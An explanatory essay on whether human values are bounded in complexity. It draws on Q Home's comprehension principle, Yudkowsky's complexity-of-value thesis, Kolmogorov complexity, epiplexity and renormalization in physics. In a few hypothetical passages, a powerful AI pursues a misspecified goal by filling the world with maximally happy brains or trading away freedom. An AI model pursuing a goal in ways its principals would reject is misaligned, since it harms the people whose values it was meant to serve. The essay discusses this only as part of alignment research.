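# Are the things people care about bounded in complexity even if fundamental physics is not?

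## The question and where it comes from

People care about their friends, their food, their health and sometimes their jewellery. All of these are physical, and matter at its finest level may behave in arbitrarily complex ways. Physicists have no final theory yet, and there is no guarantee that it will be short or that anyone will be able to understand it. The question is whether this complexity carries over to the things people care about. People pick out friends, meals and diamonds with little trouble, and follow what happens to them without knowing any physics, which suggests that the complexity of such things is limited.

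The question in this form comes from AI alignment, the field that tries to make artificial intelligence systems pursue what people want. An engineer who wants a machine to guard a diamond has to convey to it what a diamond is and what would count as harming one. How hard that is depends partly on how complicated people's values are. A person's values are what they now care about for its own sake, so someone who wants a diamond only to sell it does not value the diamond in this sense.

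### A diamond at five levels

The diamond example comes from *A single principle related to many Alignment subproblems?* (2025) by Q Home, a pseudonymous writer on LessWrong, an online forum where people have long discussed AI alignment. Q Home describes the diamond at five levels and ranks them by how likely people are to care about each.

| What a person might care about | How likely people are to care | Reason |
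|---|---|---|
| The image of the diamond | Most likely, together with the cloud of atoms | Easy to perceive and to affect |
| The cloud of atoms that people call "the diamond" | Most likely, together with the image | Easy to perceive and to affect |
| The single atoms inside it | Less likely | Very small, so hard to interact with |
| The photons (particles of light) bouncing off it | Less likely still | Very fast, though otherwise fairly easy to understand |
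| Quantum entanglements between its atoms and those of other objects | Least likely | Their logic is too different from that of everyday objects |

When particles are entangled, measurements on them agree in a way that no separate description of each particle can explain.

Every row of the table concerns variables. A variable is any feature of the world that can take different values, such as the diamond's position, its temperature, or whether it is in the safe. Here, a variable's "value" means the state it is in, not its importance to anyone. A human-relevant variable is one whose value makes a difference to what some person prefers. Whether the diamond is in the safe is human-relevant because the owner cares about it. The distance between two particular carbon atoms in the middle of the stone probably is not, since it is hard to imagine an owner who would care.

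The diamond's microstate is its complete physical state at the finest level, including the state of every atom and every entanglement. A one-carat stone contains about 10<sup>22</sup> atoms, so nobody will ever write out a full description of its microstate. The owner doesn't need one, because she is indifferent among the vast number of microstates in which the diamond is in the safe.

The image and the cloud of atoms share the top of the ranking, but the owner sees the image and infers the stone from it. The stone is therefore a latent variable, a quantity in a model that is inferred to explain observations but not observed directly. If a thief replaces the diamond with a good glass copy, the image stays the same, but the owner has still lost what she cared about. So people care about latent variables as well as what they perceive. This makes the question nontrivial, because what a person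 perceives has to fit inside a human head, while the thing behind the perception could logically have any level of complexity.

An ontology is the set of objects and properties that a mind or theory uses to describe the world. The owner's ontology contains stones, rings and safes, while a chemist's contains carbon atoms and the bonds between them. Q Home does not require the owner to think like the chemist. In the discussion below the post, Q Home counts even a caveman as able to comprehend the cloud of atoms that makes up his spear, because he knows how the spear behaves in normal circumstances.

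### Q Home's claim

On 30 April 2025, Q Home posted the claim that people by default care only about variables they could, in principle, easily comprehend or optimise. (Optimising a variable means deliberately pushing it towards a preferred value, as the owner does when she puts the diamond in the safe.) Q Home grants that "the true laws of physics can be arbitrarily complicated" but says that "the behavior of variables humans care about can't be arbitrarily complicated". Q Home calls this "the principle"; a more descriptive name is the comprehension principle. The argument for it is that people could not have come to value things nobody could grasp or influence, and that new values grow out of old ones.

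"Could" means that a person need not have thought about the thing, or even know that it exists. Q Home's example is that cave people could easily optimise the number of stone knives made of quantum waves without knowing about quantum waves, just by making more knives. "By default" allows for exceptions, such as a complicated thing that people care about because of its connection to something simpler. Q Home also accepts that the principle could be false for some value systems, but maintains that it is true of humans however wrong their beliefs about the world may be. Because the claim is about "behavior", a variable passes the test if it behaves in a simple way most of the time, even if nobody can explain why it exists or trace all its causes.

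"Easily" is the word most open to doubt. If human-relevant variables can't be arbitrarily complicated, then their complexity has some limit. But people could easily comprehend them only if that limit is low, and a reader might accept that there is a limit without accepting that it is low.

An earlier version appeared on 4 February 2025 in *Half-baked idea*, where Q Home was looking for a way to make an AI care about the real animals in a room and not their images on a camera. Q Home wrote that the true model of the world might be infinitely complex, but that the physical things behind concepts such as chairs, cars and trees must always have a simple model that works most of the time. That claim was about physical objects, and the April version extends it to ethics, language, conscious experience and mathematics.

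### The complexity of value

The idea that the things people care about are bounded in complexity would probably have surprised anyone who knew the older literature on AI alignment. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and was among the first to argue that advanced AI could be catastrophic, had spent years defending what he calls the complexity of value, a thesis that seems to conflict with this idea. LessWrong's *Complexity of Value* defines it as the thesis that human values have high Kolmogorov complexity, so they can't be summed up in a few simple rules.

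Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program, in some fixed programming language, that outputs a given object. A string of a million zeros has a very low Kolmogorov complexity, because a one-line program can print it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a high one, because no program much shorter than the record will reproduce it. Contrary to the everyday meaning of "complex", a whole can be less complex than one of its parts. In *Complexity and Intelligence*, Yudkowsky supposes that a program for the entire universe might take only 500 bits or so, enough to write down the laws of physics. A program that printed only the Earth would be far longer, because it would also have to specify where in the universe the Earth is. If he is right, the laws of physics are simple and the complicated things are particular pieces of the world, such as the microstate of one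 diamond. Q Home does not need to take a side on this, because the comprehension principle is meant to hold even in the worst case, where the complexity of the laws themselves has no limit.

To illustrate the thesis, Yudkowsky's *Complexity of value* borrows the moral philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many people and cultures seem to want for their own sake. The list starts with life and consciousness, includes health, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, virtue, friendship, justice, achievement, freedom, security, novelty and a good reputation, and ends with "etc." Yudkowsky contends that nobody could encode it in one page of Python code.

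The list could be shortened if some items are only means to others, as freedom might be to happiness. Yudkowsky tests this by looking for other ways of getting the same result. A weak agent that wanted only human happiness might give people a little more freedom, but a very powerful one would do better by filling the world with brains set to maximum happiness, with no freedom at all. Most people find that outcome repellent, so they seem to want freedom for its own sake. Trying to define a single item also reveals further preferences. Asked for "worthwhile happiness", an imagined AI first proposes tiny learning programs that receive high rewards, then a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, then a person in a simulated world. Each correction draws on a preference that did not follow from the earlier ones.

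Yudkowsky also gives a more general reason to expect that no clever formula will work, which is that most strings of data do not compress. He writes that fewer than one in 1,024 strings of 1,000 bytes will shrink to 990 bytes. The true proportion is far smaller, about one in 2<sup>80</sup>, or roughly one in a trillion trillion, because ten bytes are eighty bits. But this calculation applies to strings picked at random, whereas human values have a history, and many things with a history follow short rules. The examples therefore support his argument more than the calculation does.

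Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for an early proposal for digital money, asked what was supposed to be wrong with simple values. If a person's real values are the ones they would endorse in reflective equilibrium, after long reflection has brought their general principles and particular judgements into agreement, then much of what looks like a value might turn out to be mere behaviour that the person would discard. Yudkowsky and Wei Dai differ over boredom, for example. In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky argues that a mind with every human value except the dislike of repetition might replay a single excellent experience until the end of time. Wei Dai felt boredom but found no clear reason to turn that emotion into a preference.

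Wei Dai claimed only that nobody had shown that values must be complex, not that he had shown them to be simple. Even this may be too generous to simplicity, because theories that rest on one principle tend to contain a lot of implicit detail. A utilitarian who wants only to maximise pleasure still has to decide which physical processes count as pleasure, and whether two identical copies of a happy mind count twice. Still, Wei Dai's position is coherent, and LessWrong leaves open a similar possibility, that the morally relevant values form a manageable subset of the whole. If his suspicion is correct, it is a problem for Yudkowsky but not for Q Home, who is more likely to be right about a bound if values are simpler.

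### Why "large" and "unbounded" differ

Q Home's and Yudkowsky's views are mostly compatible, though they appear to conflict. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky imagines an "Outcome Pump", a device that repeatedly resets time until a specified outcome occurs. A user whose mother is inside a burning building sets it to increase her distance from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If the user rules out explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. Further patches leave further gaps, because the user also cares about the mother's health, her state of mind and, to a lesser degree, the family dog. Yudkowsky concludes that no wish is safe unless it includes an entire human morality. But he also grants that a brain is not infinitely complicated and that a finite message could describe every judgement its owner would make, while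 warning that "just because this complexity is finite does not make it small".

So Yudkowsky accepts a bound but insists it is large. Q Home notes in reply to a critic that Yudkowsky himself traces human values to limits on complexity, including limits on brainpower.

The two writers also measure different things. Q Home is concerned with how each variable behaves, and says that this is a different measure from Kolmogorov complexity. Yudkowsky is concerned with how long a description of all a person's preferences would have to be. Suppose the owner of the diamond cares about twenty yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stone is in the safe, whether it is real, and whether her dog is well. Each fact is very easy to follow, but twenty of them combine in 1,048,576 ways. If her approval or disapproval of the combinations followed no pattern, a full description would need one bit for each combination.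 Real preferences have plenty of pattern, so their description would be much shorter. The example shows that a description of what someone wants can be very long, though finite, even when each variable is simple.

There are three separate questions here: whether the complexity of what people care about is bounded, whether the bound is small enough to matter, and whether it helps anyone learn what people value or specify it to a machine. The finite size of the brain is a strong reason to think a bound exists, at least for the judgements a person would make. But a bound as large as a complete description of a brain would be of little practical use, and Q Home's "easily" needs a separate defence.

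How useful a bound would be depends on the task as well as on the bound's size. Q Home proposes only to keep a machine from damaging human values by accident, which may take much less information than teaching it those values in detail. Yudkowsky sets a harder task, though he allows "meta" solutions. In the discussion below Arbital's *Complexity of value*, he explains these as designs that add a level of indirection, such as an AI that learns values from labelled examples and asks about ambiguous cases. Even a short description might be hard for such an AI to learn. Yudkowsky imagines that an exact specification of worthwhile happiness takes 1,000 bytes, about a paragraph of text, and worries that the examples might leave 50 of those bytes undetermined. If those 50 bytes contained the requirement that somebody be conscious to enjoy the happiness, the AI could get the other 950 right and still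 produce a world with nothing of value in it.

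## What it means for something people value to be complex

Suppose the owner of the diamond also wants her dog to stay alive. The complexity of this could mean the complexity of the rule that picks the variable out of the microstate, of the variable's behaviour over time, or of her preference over its possible values. In the dog's case, the rule is by far the most complex of the three. It would have to take the positions and motions of some 10<sup>27</sup> atoms and correctly return "alive" or "dead", even for dogs that are asleep or under anaesthetic. Such a rule is a coarse-graining, which means that it replaces a detailed description with one that groups many microstates together. The variable's behaviour is very simple, since a dog is alive for some years and then permanently dead. Her preference for the dog to be alive is also simple.

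Behaviour can be complex even when the rule and the preference are simple. Suppose a gambler bets on heads in a long series of coin tosses. The rule depends only on which side of the coin lands up, and he always prefers heads, but the sequence of results has no pattern.

A man might have a complex preference among the numbers from 1 to 1,000, with a private feeling about each one because of birthdays, bus routes and old exam results. The number on his front door is easy to read and never changes, but if his ranking of the thousand numbers follows no pattern, it takes about 8,500 bits to write down, or roughly a kilobyte.

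In these terms, Q Home's claim is about behaviour, while the complexity-of-value thesis is mainly about rules and preferences. Yudkowsky applies the thesis to an AI that must do the right things without observing humans any further. Such an AI would need both the fact that people want their dogs to live and a way to tell live dogs from dead ones.

### Description length and running time

Kolmogorov complexity can measure all three things, provided that someone first writes them as strings of bits. Bédard and Bergeron (2022), in *An Algorithmic Approach to Emergence*, write the Kolmogorov complexity of a string *x* as

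*K*(*x*) = min { |*p*| : *U*(*p*) = *x* }

where *U* is a fixed universal computer (one that can run any program), *p* is a program, and |*p*| is its length in bits. They give the example of the first ten billion digits of pi. As far as anyone knows, each digit turns up equally often, so statistics are no help in compressing them, but a one-line formula generates them all.

The conditional complexity of *x* given *y* is the length of the shortest program that outputs *x* when it receives *y* as an input:

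*K*(*x*|*y*) = min { |*p*| : *U*(*p*, *y*) = *x* }

People rarely describe anything from scratch. A rule for deciding whether something is alive would be very long if the reader knew only about atoms, but a vet already has the concept and needs only the word. So the rule's complexity, *K*(rule), can be large while its complexity given the vet's concepts, *K*(rule | the vet's concepts), is tiny. How much an engineer has to tell a machine about human values therefore depends on what the machine already knows.

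A high *K* does not always mean that something is hard to understand. Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor*, split the complexity of a large data set *D* into two terms:

*K*(*D*) = *K*(*p*) − log<sub>2</sub> *p*(*D*)

Here *p* is the probability distribution that generated the data. *K*(*p*) is the length of the general rule, and −log<sub>2</sub> *p*(*D*) is the number of bits needed to specify the data once the rule is known. For a million tosses of the gambler's penny, the rule is "heads and tails are equally likely", and the second term is a million bits. Almost all of the record's complexity is therefore in the second term, and the rule is short enough that anyone can understand how the penny behaves.

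Which of these terms one measures can matter a good deal. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, proved that an AI system cannot both perform well in a complex environment and have a short explanation that is completely faithful to its behaviour. They found that the relevant measure of the environment's complexity for this limit is the average complexity of the outputs given the inputs, rather than the complexity of the rule linking inputs to correct outputs.

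No program can calculate *K*(*x*) for every *x*. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) also cites a theorem by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, which shows that every formal system of proof has a limit *L* and cannot prove that any particular string has a complexity above *L*. The limit is often no more than a few thousand bits, although nearly all long strings have a complexity above it. So even if someone wrote down a person's values in full, we probably couldn't prove that they had a Kolmogorov complexity of, say, a million bits. The evidence for Yudkowsky's thesis has to come from failed attempts to find a short description, which is the kind of evidence he gives.

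*K* also depends on the choice of computer, or equivalently of programming language, but only up to a point. According to the invariance theorem, any two universal computers *U* and *V* satisfy

|*K*<sub>*U*</sub>(*x*) − *K*<sub>*V*</sub>(*x*)| ≤ *C*

where the constant *C* depends on *U* and *V* but not on *x*. This is because *U* can run any program written for *V* once it has an interpreter, which is a program that translates *V*'s instructions into its own. If one puts the interpreter in front of the shortest program for *V*, the result is a program for *U* that is longer only by the length of the interpreter. The same works in the other direction.

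A short program may take a very long time to run. In 1988 the physicist Charles Bennett proposed measuring this by logical depth, the number of steps that a nearly shortest program needs to produce a string. The depth of *x* is the smallest running time among programs that output *x* and are no longer than *K*(*x*) + *s*, where *s* is the number of extra bits allowed. A record of coin tosses is shallow, because its shortest program just prints it. The digits of pi are much simpler but deeper, because a program has to compute them.

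### Q Home's measure

In *A single principle related to many Alignment subproblems?*, Q Home instead measures how easy things are to comprehend and optimise. A green ball in someone's field of view is easier to comprehend if it moves continuously instead of teleporting, changes direction smoothly, moves slowly compared with other things in view, and does not have countless separate parts. A variable is easier to optimise if it changes in step with simple actions. By this measure, a chair is easier than a fly, which is small and fast, or the Empire State Building, which is too big to move or to observe in detail. A train and a dog are harder to rank because the train is faster and larger, but has no brain and has to stay on its track. Q Home accepts that fitting such comparisons onto a single scale requires arbitrary choices and loses information.

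This measure and Kolmogorov complexity can rank things in opposite orders. A lamp that flashes 10,000 times a second in perfect rhythm has a very short description, but nobody can follow the flashes, which look like a steady light. A balloon drifting on a light breeze is easy to watch, but an exact record of its path would be long because every small gust changes its course.

The gambler's penny is an awkward case for Q Home. It has only two states and stays in one long enough for anyone to see, but the gambler cares about it even though it switches unpredictably and he can't influence it. Q Home could answer that the gambler really wants money, which is a better-behaved variable, but children enjoy rolling a six even when nothing is at stake. So people seem able to care about unpredictable things, as long as they can see how they turn out.

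### Fractals, random numbers and Go

The Mandelbrot set is a set of points in the plane, each standing for a number *c*. The test for each point starts from zero and repeatedly squares the current number and adds *c*. The point belongs to the set if the results never grow without limit. This rule fits on one line, but the set's boundary shows new detail at every magnification. TristanTrim, a commenter on Q Home's post, suggested that human values might be like this. Their Kolmogorov complexity would then be very low, but the world would still have to meet very exact conditions to satisfy them.

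Q Home replied that the claim relies on a different measure of simplicity. The difference matters, although TristanTrim did not see how. People may be unable to comprehend or optimise a variable even when its description is short. Suppose someone wants a mural of the Mandelbrot set that is accurate to the nearest millimetre. A painter can satisfy her, and she can check the work. The description is just as short if she wants the mural to be accurate at every scale, but no mural could be, because paint consists of molecules. She could not even see how far it fell short.

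Q Home's own test case is an imagined pseudorandom number generator inside the video game *Super Mario Bros.* Such a generator is a short program that turns a small starting number, the seed, into a long sequence that looks random. Q Home asks what a player would care about. Mario's position is the most likely candidate, since it changes smoothly and responds to the buttons in a simple way. The generator's current value is among the least likely, because it jumps about very fast and has little to do with what the player does. But a player could quite naturally care whether the game has a generator at all, perhaps because it would be dull without one. The generator's presence hardly ever changes, so it is easy to follow.

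Neither Kolmogorov complexity nor logical depth captures what is hard about the generator's value. If a generator turns a 128-bit seed into a billion bits, a short program for the billion bits consists of the generator and the seed, and it runs quickly. The difficulty lies in predicting the sequence without the seed. Finzi and colleagues therefore measure complexity relative to an observer with limited computing time. Among all the programs *P* that run within the time limit and assign probabilities to the data *X*, they choose the one that minimises

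|*P*| + E[log<sub>2</sub> 1/*P*(*X*)]

They call the length of this program, |*P*|, the epiplexity of the data, which is the amount of structure the observer can learn. The other term, time-bounded entropy, is the average number of bits the observer still needs to encode the data. They proved that the output of a secure generator has almost no epiplexity and nearly the maximum time-bounded entropy. (Nobody has proved that such generators exist, but modern cryptography assumes they do.) This result is much closer to how a player sees the generator, as a source of noise with nothing to learn.

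Finzi and colleagues also showed by experiment that rules of the same length can produce very different behaviour. They used elementary cellular automata, rows of black and white cells in which a fixed rule determines each cell's next colour from its present colour and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules, so eight bits can specify any of them. The researchers trained language models to predict what a row of 64 cells would look like after 48 steps. With rule 15, the models quickly reached the best possible predictions. With rule 30 they made no progress, and with rule 54 they kept improving as computing power increased.

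The researchers then compared models that predicted the final row of rule 54 directly with models that worked through intermediate steps. When computing power was scarce, the direct models did better, probably by learning a growing catalogue of moving patterns and what happens when they collide. Above a certain amount of computing power, the step-by-step models suddenly did better, and their solution had a much shorter description. So when computing time is limited, the most useful description can be longer than the shortest one. The same is presumably true of people, who predict what a dog will do from the many facts they know about dogs, not by applying the laws of physics to its atoms.

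The goal of the board game Go is simple to understand but hard to achieve. The rules are short, each game has one result, and players prefer to win. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned to play Go, chess and shogi at a superhuman level from little more than the rules and a general learning algorithm. Its trained networks take up megabytes, as Finzi and colleagues point out for chess, but their Kolmogorov complexity is low because anyone with the rules, the algorithm and the random seed could reproduce them. Doing so would take thousands of hours on specialised chips, so the networks have great logical depth.

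A beginner can understand what winning at Go means on the first day and still be unable to beat a strong opponent after years of practice. This is a difficulty for Q Home's phrase "optimize or comprehend", which treats optimizing and comprehending as if they went together. The claim covers goals like winning at Go only if being easy to comprehend is enough.

### Complex values and complex outcomes

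Wei Dai has argued that complex values need not lead to complex outcomes. He imagined an alien with all the values of a typical human and one more, a far stronger desire to fill the universe with "orgasmium", matter arranged to experience only pleasure. As long as the alien cannot do this, it is hard to tell apart from a human. But if it passed its values on to a superintelligent AI, the universe would end up rather simple, even though the alien's values are no less complex than a human's.

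He thought something similar might be true of people. Most human desires are easy to satisfy fully with the resources of a galaxy, so the few that are harder to satisfy might largely determine what the future looks like. This assumes that total value is the sum of the separate values. If pleasure were worth nothing without freedom, freedom would remain just as important no matter how much pleasure there was.

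Simple values can also lead to outcomes that look very complex, as the goal of winning at Go does, but there is a limit to how complex such an outcome can be in Kolmogorov's sense. If there are finitely many possible outcomes, a program can go through the list, score each one and print the best. For some constant *c*, therefore,

*K*(best outcome) ≤ *K*(list of possible outcomes) + *K*(preference) + *c*

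The program might have to run for longer than the age of the universe, so this doesn't measure how hard it is to find the best outcome. The list may also take a very long time to describe, because what is possible in the real world depends on very many details, such as where the stars are.

People with fairly simple values might build something as complex as a modern city because they have to pursue those values in complicated circumstances, so we can't infer the complexity of people's values from the complexity of what they build.

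### Choosing the language

Charlie Steiner, who writes about AI alignment, raised a more serious problem in a comment on Q Home's *A single principle related to many Alignment subproblems?*. Every measure of simplicity depends on the language used to describe things, and people can choose different languages. Steiner thought Q Home assumed that humans and machines would share a single scale of complexity. If they don't, an AI might do something simple in its own internal representation but complicated in human terms.

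Q Home replied that there are many somewhat different scales, but any of them will do because humans and the AI share them all. One can start with properties that people definitely find easy and gradually relax them. Q Home expects this to capture all the important human-relevant variables long before it reaches the limits of what the best mathematicians and physicists can understand, because people rarely need that knowledge to live a life full of value.

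The invariance theorem gives Q Home some support. A change of language shifts every complexity by at most a constant, so if two things differ enough in complexity, the same one is more complex in either language. The microstate of a diamond would take something like 10<sup>22</sup> bits to describe, and an interpreter that translates between languages perhaps a few million, so the microstate is more complex than the diamond's position in any reasonable language. But the constant can easily exceed smaller differences. Yudkowsky's imagined specification of worthwhile happiness is only 1,000 bytes long, and one could design a language that has a single symbol for it.

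Even a very small constant can change which of two ideas is simpler. The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed this in the 1950s with the invented word "grue". In a common version of his example, an object is "grue" if it is green before a certain date or blue after it, and "bleen" if it is blue before the date or green after it. English speakers have to mention the date to define "grue", but someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to mention it to define "green". In that person's language, "all emeralds are grue" is a simpler theory than "all emeralds are green", even though translating between that language and English takes only a sentence.

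Q Home's properties are open to the same objection. An emerald that stays green changes abruptly from grue to bleen on the chosen date, so whether something changes continuously depends on the variables used to describe it. Q Home deals with this by choosing the variables in advance: those of human perception, and properties that people find easy to understand. This is good enough if the claim is only about people, because people do see emeralds as green, and the scale only has to fit them.

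This answer to Steiner's objection is weaker for machines. A machine would have to use the human scale even if another scale suited it better. To meet that requirement, Q Home assumes that the AI forms its concepts in a special language designed to make their complexity measurable, but admits to not knowing how to apply the idea directly to neural networks, which are what the leading AI companies build. The objection therefore does little to weaken the claim that human-relevant variables are simple by human standards, but it remains a problem for anyone who wants an AI to recognise those variables.

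### Finding a dog in a model

Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, told Q Home that the idea he or she was looking for already existed and was called the Kolmogorov structure function. Kolmogorov proposed it in 1974 as a way of separating the pattern in data from the noise. A model of a string *x*, in this theory, is a finite set *S* of strings that includes *x*. Vereshchagin and Vitányi, in *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection*, define the function as

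*h*<sub>*x*</sub>(*a*) = min { log<sub>2</sub> |*S*| : *x* ∈ *S*, *K*(*S*) ≤ *a* }

where |*S*| is the number of strings in the set. The number *a* is a budget, in bits, for describing the set. The function gives the number of bits that one still needs to pick out *x* from the smallest set that the budget allows.

Let *x* be a string of 1,000 binary digits in which the first 500 are zeros and the rest come from coin tosses. A very short description is enough to specify the set of all binary strings of that length, and picking out *x* from that set takes 1,000 bits. A slightly longer description can specify the set of those that begin with 500 zeros, which reduces the number of bits needed to pick out *x* to 500. The remaining digits have no pattern, so each further bit of description can only specify one more toss and reduces that number by only one.

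Vereshchagin and Vitányi illustrate the use of such models with a picture of rain. A sender with a low-capacity channel can transmit only that the picture shows rain, and the receiver can fill in the drops at random. For most purposes the result serves as well as the original, even though the drops are in different places.

Q Home wanted a formal theory that could measure the complexity of different kinds of model and identify the same object, such as a diamond, in two models. Q Home thought the structure function might measure complexity but could not see how it would identify objects. Gietelink Oldenziel answered that two models of the same data are two sets that both contain the same string.

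Q Home doubted that a real diamond is a member of any such set. Suppose *x* is a very long video of dogs, so each model is a set of videos. One of the programs that generate these sets might simulate the physics of atoms, in which case the dogs would be stable clouds of atoms somewhere inside the simulation. The structure function depends only on which videos the program generates and on the program's length, so it does not help find the clouds, and neither would a measure of how similar two videos are. Gietelink Oldenziel called this a very good question and suggested further reading.

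Q Home is right about this. The theory counts any two programs that generate the same set as the same model, however differently they work inside. Q Home proposes allowing only programs whose internal parts resemble simple patterns in what people perceive. If a simple program can describe the dog-shaped patches in the video, a program with a similar structure should be able to describe the physical things that cause them, and the dogs would be easy to find in that second program. The proposal is still a sketch, and Q Home says it depends on facts about human values that nobody has yet worked out.

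The structure function may still be of some use. Bédard and Bergeron consider strings for which it drops several times, and treat each drop as a new level at which one can describe the data. In their toy example, a computer simulates a gas of particles on a grid. One drop comes when the budget is large enough for the model to include the laws of motion, the number of particles and the size of the grid. They expect another at a larger budget, when the model can also include the pseudorandom generator that chose the starting positions. They proved that one can compute a simpler level's model from a more complex level's with a limited amount of extra information, and that this amount is small when the levels are close together. A detailed physical model of the video would thus contain most of the information in a cruder model of moving shapes, although this does not show which part of the detailed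 model is the dog.

Mathematics does not guarantee that such levels exist for the things people care about. Vereshchagin and Vitányi proved that, within some obvious limits, a structure function can have any shape, so for some strings it never drops sharply. If records of dogs and diamonds do have a level at which a short description captures most of what matters to people, the reason must be the physics of dogs and diamonds.

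## How simple large-scale behaviour arises from intricate physics

The laws physicists have found so far are short. The Standard Model, which describes every known particle and every known force except gravity, fits on a page and needs about two dozen measured constants. The central equation of general relativity, which describes gravity, fits on one line. Arbitrarily complicated physics is still a concern because nobody knows how to combine the two theories, and the laws underlying them could be much longer.

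### Could the basic laws be endlessly complicated?

In the 1950s the physicist David Bohm proposed that nature has infinitely many levels, each with laws that hold only approximately. The philosopher Jonathan Schaffer argues that there is no evidence for a fundamental level, since quarks and electrons may have parts, which may have parts, and so on forever. Callender (2001), in *Why Be a Fundamentalist*, replied that he found Schaffer's arguments unconvincing.

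Even if physics had infinitely many levels, its laws could still have finite complexity. If the same structure repeated at every level, one short rule could describe them all, just as one describes the Mandelbrot set at every magnification. The complexity would be unlimited only if the levels kept adding structure that did not follow from the others.

A short law can also contain unlimited information in its constants. Physicists know none of the Standard Model's constants to more than about a dozen digits. If one of them has infinitely many digits with no pattern, no finite program could print the exact law. In practice, this matters only if the later digits affect large objects.

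The Danish physicist Holger Bech Nielsen went further than Bohm or Schaffer and assumed from the start that the basic laws are complicated. His programme is called random dynamics, and a chapter of the *Proceedings to the 7th Workshop 'What Comes Beyond the Standard Models'* (2004) describes its bottom layer as irreducibly complex and random. The hope is that almost any such layer would produce the familiar laws at low energies, which here include everything in daily life. Nielsen's slogan, in *Imaginary part of action, Future functioning as hidden variables* (2009), is that "almost all theories would turn out right" about the laws we observe. If so, the complexity of the basic laws would hardly matter for the things people care about, such as dogs or diamonds.

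According to *Raumzeitkonzeptionen in der Quantengravitation (Spacetime in Quantum Gravity)* (2011), random dynamics has yielded some of nature's apparent symmetries as approximate results of averaging over chaos. But Nielsen himself called its starting point "very speculative", and it is still far from yielding all of known physics.

A chapter of the *Proceedings to the 12th Workshop 'What Comes Beyond the Standard Models'* (2009) argues that no finite theory could explain everything, because a finite system of axioms is either incomplete or inconsistent. This argument is weak, because incompleteness limits what people can prove from a set of laws, and the laws could still determine everything that happens. The chapter's better argument is that simple laws emerge from complicated interactions in solids and liquids. Physicists know a good deal about these materials at both small and large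 scales, so they can study how the small-scale details disappear at larger scales.

### Why most details stop mattering

The main tool for explaining this is renormalization. A physicist replaces a detailed description of a system with a slightly coarser one, for example by keeping only every second atom in a grid, and works out which parameters the coarser description needs to give the same large-scale behaviour. The physicist then rescales the system and repeats the process many times. Quinn, Abbott and colleagues explain in *Information geometry of multiparameter models* (2021) that a small change in a "relevant" parameter greatly changes the large-scale behaviour, while the effect of changing an "irrelevant" one shrinks exponentially. Usually only a few combinations of parameters are relevant.

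Machta, Chachra and colleagues (2013), in *Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models*, measured this loss of detail with the Fisher information matrix, which shows how much a model's predictions change when its parameters change. Suppose a model with parameters *θ* gives each possible observation *x* a probability *P*<sub>*θ*</sub>(*x*). The matrix has one entry for each pair of parameters *μ* and *ν*:

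*g*<sub>*μν*</sub> = −Σ<sub>*x*</sub> *P*<sub>*θ*</sub>(*x*) ∂² log *P*<sub>*θ*</sub>(*x*) / ∂*θ*<sub>*μ*</sub>∂*θ*<sub>*ν*</sub>

Each entry measures how sharply the logarithm of the probability curves as the two parameters vary, averaged over everything one might observe. Each eigenvector of the matrix is a combination of parameters, and its eigenvalue measures how easily observations reveal a change in that combination. If one eigenvalue is 10<sup>10</sup> times smaller than another, measuring its combination equally well takes about 10<sup>10</sup> times as much data.

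Machta and colleagues applied this to particles that hop along a line of sites. At each step, a particle stays put or moves up to three sites left or right, so the model has seven parameters, one probability for each outcome. They set all seven to 1/7 and calculated how well someone who saw only the particles' positions after *t* steps could detect a small change in these probabilities. After one step, all seven were equally easy to measure, because the share of particles at each site directly gives one of the probabilities. After a few more steps, some combinations of the parameters were far harder to measure than others.

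A short calculation shows why. The average hop is zero, and its variance (the average squared distance) is (9 + 4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4 + 9)/7 = 4. The variances of independent hops add, so the variance after *t* steps is 4*t*. Other details of the seven probabilities affect only the finer shape of the distribution. One measure of shape is the excess kurtosis, the average fourth power of the distance divided by the square of the variance, minus 3. It is zero for a bell curve. For a single hop, the average fourth power is (81 + 16 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 16 + 81)/7 = 28, so the excess kurtosis is 28/16 − 3 = −1.25. After *t* steps it is −1.25/*t*.

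| Steps | Variance | Typical distance from the start (sites) | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | −1.25 |
| 10 | 40 | 6.3 | −0.125 |
| 100 | 400 | 20 | −0.0125 |
| 1,000 | 4,000 | 63 | −0.00125 |

After 1,000 steps the distribution is very close to a bell curve, which takes only two numbers to describe, its centre and its width. The centre depends on the drift, or average hop, and the width on the spread of the hops. Machta and colleagues found that the eigenvalue for drift grows in proportion to *t*<sup>1/2</sup>, while the one for spread falls as *t*<sup>−1/2</sup> and the one for kurtosis as *t*<sup>−5/2</sup>. If particles can also appear or vanish, the rate at which this happens matters even more than drift. Someone who wants to predict how a dye diffuses through still water therefore doesn't need to know the angle between the bonds in a water molecule, and could not discover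 that angle by watching the dye.

The hopping model becomes simple because its fluctuations average out, but large-scale behaviour can depend on very few parameters even when fluctuations don't average out. The Ising model represents a magnet as a grid of "spins", each of which points up or down and influences its neighbours. At the critical temperature, where the material is about to become magnetic, patches of aligned spins come in all sizes. Machta and colleagues simulated a grid of 64 by 64 spins at this temperature, with one parameter for an outside magnetic field and twelve for the influence of spins on others at various distances and in various directions. They ignored half the spins in a chequerboard pattern, then half of those that remained, and so on, and calculated how well the parameters could be inferred from the remaining spins.

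This coarse-graining left two combinations of parameters almost intact: the magnetic field and the difference between the temperature and its critical value. The other eleven became harder to detect with every round, and Quinn and colleagues report that their eigenvalues shrink to about a half, a quarter or an eighth each time. The Ising model also describes the critical point at which the difference between a liquid and its vapour disappears, although a fluid has no spins.

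Transtrum, Machta and colleagues (2015) review similar hierarchies in models of biochemical reactions, insect flight and particle accelerators in *Sloppiness and Emergent Theories in Physics, Biology, and Beyond*. They argue that these hierarchies are why people can understand a world whose complete description would be hopelessly complex. The explanation depends partly on what people observe. Machta and colleagues point out that no hierarchy should be expected when experiments measure one parameter at a time. But nearly everything people see and handle consists of vast numbers of atoms, so people mostly encounter the atoms' collective behaviour.

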